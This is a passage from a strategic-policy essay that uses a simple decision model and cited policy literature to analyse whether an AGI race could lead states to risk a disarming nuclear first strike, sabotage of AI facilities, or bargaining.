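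Faster computers and better models could narrow the range of climate predictions, although researchers still lack basic data on what modern cities contain and how rubble burns. Better predictions might not favour the attacker, since they could show that harvests would fail. No existing technology could remove soot from the stratosphere.

AI would have even less power over how other governments reacted. It could predict their decisions, perhaps well, but it could not make them trust a state that had just destroyed another's nuclear forces. If the attacker had relied on AI to find submarines, its success would also show that submarines were no longer safe. Britain, France and Russia would then have good reason to change how they protected theirs, or to launch the missiles on board before the submarines were destroyed.

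## Whether the stakes of an AI race raise the damage a leader would accept

A race for AGI could make waiting look worse, which would work against the deterrent effect of smoke, fallout and angry third countries. In the decision rule, raising W, the expected loss from waiting, lowers the chance of success a leader needs before attacking. If a failed strike brings a loss of 100 and a successful one a loss of 2, raising W from 10 to 60 cuts the required chance from about 92 percent to about 41 percent.

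The same change also raises the damage a leader would accept. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that ten explosions bring the loss to 100 and each does equal harm. A leader who expects to lose 10 by waiting would accept less than one explosion on average, while one who expects to lose 60 would accept almost six.

| Loss from waiting (W) | Chance of success needed | Average explosions the leader would accept |
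|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 0.8 |
| 20 | 82% | 1.8 |
| 40 | 61% | 3.9 |
| 60 | 41% | 5.9 |
| 80 | 20% | 8.0 |

Higher stakes make the attacker's technical task only slightly easier if the leader still counts a single explosion as failure. If each of 600 warheads survives or is stopped independently of the others, a leader with a W of 60 needs a 99.85 percent chance of stopping each one, compared with 99.99 percent when W is 10. The stakes matter more when a single mistake would let many warheads survive together. Suppose five separate mistakes, such as missing a submarine, each have a ten percent chance of ruining the strike. The chance of avoiding all five is 59 percent. That is enough for the leader with a W of 60, who needs a 41 percent chance of success, but not for the leader with a W of 10, who needs 92 percent.

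The 41 percent figure assumes that even a failed strike would end the race. If the rival still had an even chance of reaching AGI and imposing the loss of 60 after a failed strike, the expected loss from failure would be 130, and the required chance of success would rise to 55 percent.

### What a leader would have to believe

A W of 60 means that waiting is more than half as bad as a failed nuclear attack. To expect that, a leader would have to believe that AGI is near, that its first owner would gain lasting dominance, that the owner would use this dominance ruinously, and that nothing short of a nuclear attack could prevent it. Suppose that if all four beliefs are true, waiting costs 100, as much as a failed strike, and that otherwise it costs 10. Then:

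*W = 10 + 90 × the chance that all four beliefs are true*

That chance is the product of the four probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier beliefs are true.

| Confidence in each belief | Chance that all four are true | W | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 16 | 86% |
| 70% | 24% | 32 | 70% |
| 80% | 41% | 47 | 54% |
| 90% | 66% | 69 | 32% |

A leader would have to be about 86 percent sure of each belief for W to reach 60. A leader who thinks each belief is 50 percent likely still needs an 86 percent chance of success, which is not much lower than before.

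The table could make a real leader look more cautious than they are, because people who accept one of these beliefs often accept the others. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, thinks the risk of conflict over AI probably depends on whether national leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that the technology will transform the world. A leader who accepts the whole argument may be 90 percent sure of each step. Clark points out that government advisers therefore face a dilemma, since explaining how powerful AI could become may also make an attack more likely.

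The claim that AGI is near has become easier to believe. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Karl Mueller of RAND did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Sarah Kreps thought it was 15 to 30 years away. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's forecast than to Kreps's.

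Lasting dominance is more doubtful. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, summarises the argument that the first state with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, could use it to build still better AI, improve its cyber weapons and speed up military research until even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, instead expects many small steps, with some fields advancing much faster than others and many advantages taking years to show up in manufactured goods. He may be underestimating the pace of AI research, but even if software improves very quickly, a state still has to build the weapons and train people to use them, which gives its rival some time to respond.

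A dominant state also might not ruin its rival. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a confrontation with China might waste resources the United States could put into its own rapid growth, and would sacrifice the gains from trade. Chinese leaders have reasons to doubt that the United States would hold back, since it has sometimes overthrown governments it opposed. They might also fear that the Americans would lose control of their AI, which could then disempower both countries. But a Chinese AGI would carry a similar danger, so that fear is a better reason to slow everyone down than to win the race.

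Delaney guesses that there is about a 70 percent chance that Chinese leaders will come to believe China would be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence. This suggests that W could rise a good deal in the next few years, even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

So far there is little sign that the stakes of an AI race would lead leaders to accept more damage. Mazarr writes that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it can and then use the technology better. Chinese leaders may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. A government that thinks this way has little reason to start a war over who reaches AGI first.

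### The risk of preventive war

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, give the most direct analysis of whether AGI could lead to preventive war. They identify four variables:

- the size, speed and other features of the expected shift in power
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
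- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, whether through war or through excessive demands once the rival is stronger

In the decision rule, the expected shift in power and the inevitability of conflict determine W. The strategy's effectiveness is its chance of success, and its costs are part of the losses from a successful or failed strike.

Burdette and Demelash used these variables to examine three scenarios in which pressure to act early might lead to war. They concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks in general, including ones much smaller than a war.

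According to Clark, Burdette and Demelash think the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if the changes would be rapid and the first state's lead would last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can still hope to catch up. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing and hardening data centres and building spare ones, so that an attack would achieve less. But they write that a leader might still "roll the iron dice" if they expect to end up at the mercy of enemies "committed to their destruction" and think force could prevent this without a general war.

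That last condition matters a great deal for a disarming strike. Burdette and Demelash discuss many kinds of attack. A leader could bomb a few data centres in the hope that the conflict would stay limited, but nobody could expect that after attacking hundreds of nuclear weapons. If preventive war over AGI is unlikely, a disarming nuclear strike must be much less likely.

### When losing looks worse than nuclear damage

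If a leader thinks losing the race would be worse than a failed nuclear strike, W is greater than F and the required chance of success falls to zero, so any attack that might work would look better than waiting.

An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the AI race is already leading states to reason this way. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. In this region, states keep racing despite a high probability of catastrophe because they regard certain defeat and loss of sovereignty as worse. The essay concludes that mutual assured destruction no longer deters them.

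But the essay is about releasing an unsafe AI system before the rival does, which is a different gamble from a nuclear attack. If an uncontrolled AGI would endanger everyone regardless of who built it, a state that drops out of the race still faces the danger from its rival's system, so racing may add fairly little to its risk. Most of the risk of nuclear retaliation, by contrast, comes from the decision to attack. A leader could race to build a dangerous AI and still refuse to launch a first strike without contradiction.

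Brundage's argument is closer to the nuclear case. He worries that if a state believes its rival is close to developing an unstoppable cyber weapon, or AI that could instantly neutralise the state's nuclear deterrent, the perceived need to strike first, even with incomplete information, "could become overwhelming". He adds that Cold War governments had years to develop ideas like mutual assured destruction and build contacts between their militaries, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. He does not say that losing the race would be worse than nuclear war, and the attacker he describes might target the AI project rather than the rival's missiles.

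One reply is that nuclear retaliation would seem more real to a leader than losing an AI race. An adviser can name the cities that might be destroyed tomorrow and estimate how many people would die. The harm from losing the race is years away, depends on several disputed predictions and might never happen. Leaders have long understood what nuclear weapons would do to their own countries, as Harold Macmillan's remark about eight bombs suggests, but nobody has a comparable picture of life under a rival's AGI.

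But leaders might find defeat much easier to imagine after a rival's AI had shut down their power grid or exposed the positions of their submarines. Kreps thinks the main danger is uncertainty about what a rival has achieved, because states that can't tell tend to assume the worst. She would prefer AGI to arrive quickly and in the open. Her argument works best if openness would show that the gap between rivals is small, because learning that one side was about to win might make the other more frightened.

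James Fearon replies that losing an AI race would be much less harmful than people fear as long as the loser kept a nuclear arsenal that could survive an attack. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it. The United States is far richer and has much more firepower, but it has not made Kim Jong Un give up his weapons. Fearon expects that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival or force it to give way on its most important interests.

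If he is right, the state that loses the race might lose markets, influence and perhaps a dispute over Taiwan, but it would keep its independence. That probably puts W much closer to 20 than to 60. The reply fails if AGI could disable the loser's arsenal, as Brundage's frightened leader expects. W therefore depends heavily on whether the state that is behind trusts its own deterrent.

### The state that is behind

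The state behind in AI has the stronger reason to attack but is less able to. It might attack with only a 41 percent chance of success, but it would have to find and destroy the weapons of a rival with better sensors, better software and possibly better missile defences. China's 600 or so warheads are too few to aim two at each of the 400 American silo-based missiles, and an attack on the silos would leave the American submarines at sea untouched. Even a desperate Chinese leader would struggle to put the chance of success at 10 percent.

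China would do better to use the same resources to protect its own weapons. It could send more submarines to sea and disperse its launchers, which would reduce the main danger of losing the race without the need to start a war. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, predicts that countries will adopt high-risk strategies to preserve their ability to threaten a nuclear strike. Those strategies could include the risky launch procedures that Sam Winter-Levy worries about. But they do not require a disarming strike, which a state that is behind could hardly carry out.

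### The state that is ahead

The state that is ahead has a better chance of success but usually less to fear from waiting. If its rival catches up, the two countries return to something like the balance they have now. If that loss is set at 15, the required chance of success is about 87 percent. While the state's lead is growing, a disarming strike should also get easier every month, so it has no reason to hurry.

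A government is most tempted to strike when its lead is about to shrink. It might believe that it could disarm its rival this year but not next year, and that the rival would become dangerous once it had AGI too. If its leaders also thought that no later effort would restore their position, which Truman's advisers did not think in 1950, their W could be much higher than 15.

This may partly be why Burdette and Demelash consider a war to preserve a monopoly more likely than a war to prevent one. A state that already has AGI can also plan its attack with the better AI, and it knows much more about what the technology can do than a state trying to prevent a monopoly, which has to act on a forecast.

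But a state with such an advantage could also keep it without a nuclear attack. It could restrict its rival's access to computer chips, sabotage the rival's AI projects or keep improving its own AI. An AGI good enough to find nearly every submarine should also be good at these things, so the leader would have to prefer a nuclear attack to all of them before choosing to strike.

Each side's fears can also increase the other's. If the leading state expects its rival to panic, its own W must include the chance of being attacked. The rival then has more reason to fear a disarming strike. RAND's analysts studied this mutual fear in the 1980s, but an AI breakthrough could set it off without a dispute over territory.

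### Sabotage

W is the expected loss if the state takes the best alternative to a disarming strike, which may be something other than doing nothing. A state worried about a rival's AI could attack the rival's data centres, steal the technology or negotiate. The better these options work, the lower W is.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 report by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out a deterrence strategy centred on sabotage, called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one state tries to dominate the world through superintelligence, its rivals disable the project, starting with covert cyber attacks and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. Because every state expects this, none should make the attempt.

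In a paper for RAND, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the proposal. Mazarr later summarised their objections. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither would have good enough intelligence to know when to attack. Progress in AI has no obvious threshold that would justify a war. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted might also be able to block the attack. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which both sides constantly looked for signs that the other was about to win.

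Although these are strong objections to relying on sabotage to keep the peace, even unreliable sabotage can lower W. Suppose a leader faces a W of 60, and sabotage has an even chance of cutting that loss to 20 but adds 5 because the rival may retaliate. W falls to 45, and the chance of success needed for a disarming strike rises from 41 to 56 percent. A leader would also have good reason to try sabotage before a strike, because a failed attempt need not destroy the leader's own country.

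Delaney lists six possible actions in order of severity: cyber attacks, deniable sabotage, assassinations of researchers, conventional missile strikes, small nuclear strikes on AI facilities, and nuclear explosions high above the country to destroy electronics. He thinks each is much less likely than the milder ones. A disarming strike is not on the list, and it would be an indirect way to stop an AI project, because destroying missiles leaves the data centres intact. It would make sense only to protect the attacker from retaliation for whatever it did next.

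Hardening data centres makes sabotage less likely to succeed, which should discourage limited attacks, but it also removes the alternatives that keep a frightened rival's W low. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might therefore want data centres in remote places and with imperfect cyber security. That would be hard to accept for a government that also wants to protect its AI from thieves and terrorists.

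The strategy that Frelinger and Mueller call "AGI Rideout" avoids part of this problem. Under it, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, whoever reached AGI first. A country that expects to survive coming second has a lower W and less reason to attack.

### Bargaining

A disarming strike is so dangerous that a leader should prefer almost any believable deal. If the strike has a 30 percent chance of success, the expected loss from attacking is about 71. A leader who expects to lose 80 by waiting would attack without a deal, but would do better to accept any agreement that brought the expected loss below 71. The leading state also gains from a deal because it avoids being attacked.

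The promise would be hard to believe because a state that is about to become much stronger cannot easily bind itself not to exploit its strength later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Delaney doubts that the United States could do anything beforehand that would constrain it once it was dominant. One idea he considers is to write into the rules for American AI models that they must not help overthrow foreign governments, and must block attempts to build a replacement without that rule. China would need some way to check this, and the United States might refuse to accept the constraint.

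Mazarr proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and back the promise with transparency and cooperation against shared dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism. He accepts that the countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he also wants the United States to keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Pride could also hinder cooperation. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that leaders may be very reluctant to give up any national autonomy, even when coordination requires it.

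An agreement could prevent a first strike without solving all these problems. One that had only an even chance of holding, but cut the loss from 80 to 20 if it held, would lower W to 50. The strike's required chance of success would then rise from 20 to 51 percent, which is more than a state behind in AI could expect to have.

### Leaders who accept large risks

The decision rule assumes that a leader compares average losses, but people often don't. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants chose between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble had a larger expected loss, 3,200, but 92 percent chose it. A leader who regards losing the AI race as certain may likewise gamble on a first strike, even if its expected loss is larger.

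The size of this effect depends on how quickly additional losses come to matter less to the leader. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated from choices about hypothetical sums of money that a loss feels about as bad as its size raised to the power of 0.88. Applying this to all three losses lowers the required chance from 41 to 37 percent when W is 60, and from 92 to 90 percent when W is 10. For an extreme risk-taker, who feels only the square root of each loss, the figures are 26 and 80 percent. Even that leader would need much better odds than a state behind in AI is likely to have. Choices about hypothetical money are also weak evidence of how anyone would choose between defeat and the destruction of several cities.

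Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, can also restrain a leader. A president whose cities are intact may find it unbearable to risk them, particularly if their destruction would follow from the president's own order. But a government used to having the only AGI may feel a rival's success as a loss, while a government that never had that monopoly may see it as a missed gain. This could be another reason to expect more wars to keep a monopoly than to prevent one.

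Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 shows how much a government may risk when waiting looks ruinous. Japan's leaders knew that American industry was far larger than theirs. But an oil embargo was draining their reserves, and they thought the alternative to war was to give up their conquests in China. They hoped for a short war and a negotiated peace. They did not expect to lose whole cities within an hour, so the attack illustrates desperation more than indifference to nuclear retaliation.

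A leader's personal losses may also differ from the country's. A dictator who expects a rival's AGI to bring down the regime could face prison or death, even if most citizens would live much as before. Fearon points out that Kim probably cares more about keeping power than any other government cares about removing him. For such a ruler, W might be close to F. But to carry out a disarming strike, a leader needs planners, submarine crews and missile officers to cooperate, and many of them could expect to survive a change of government and would lose far more in a nuclear war.
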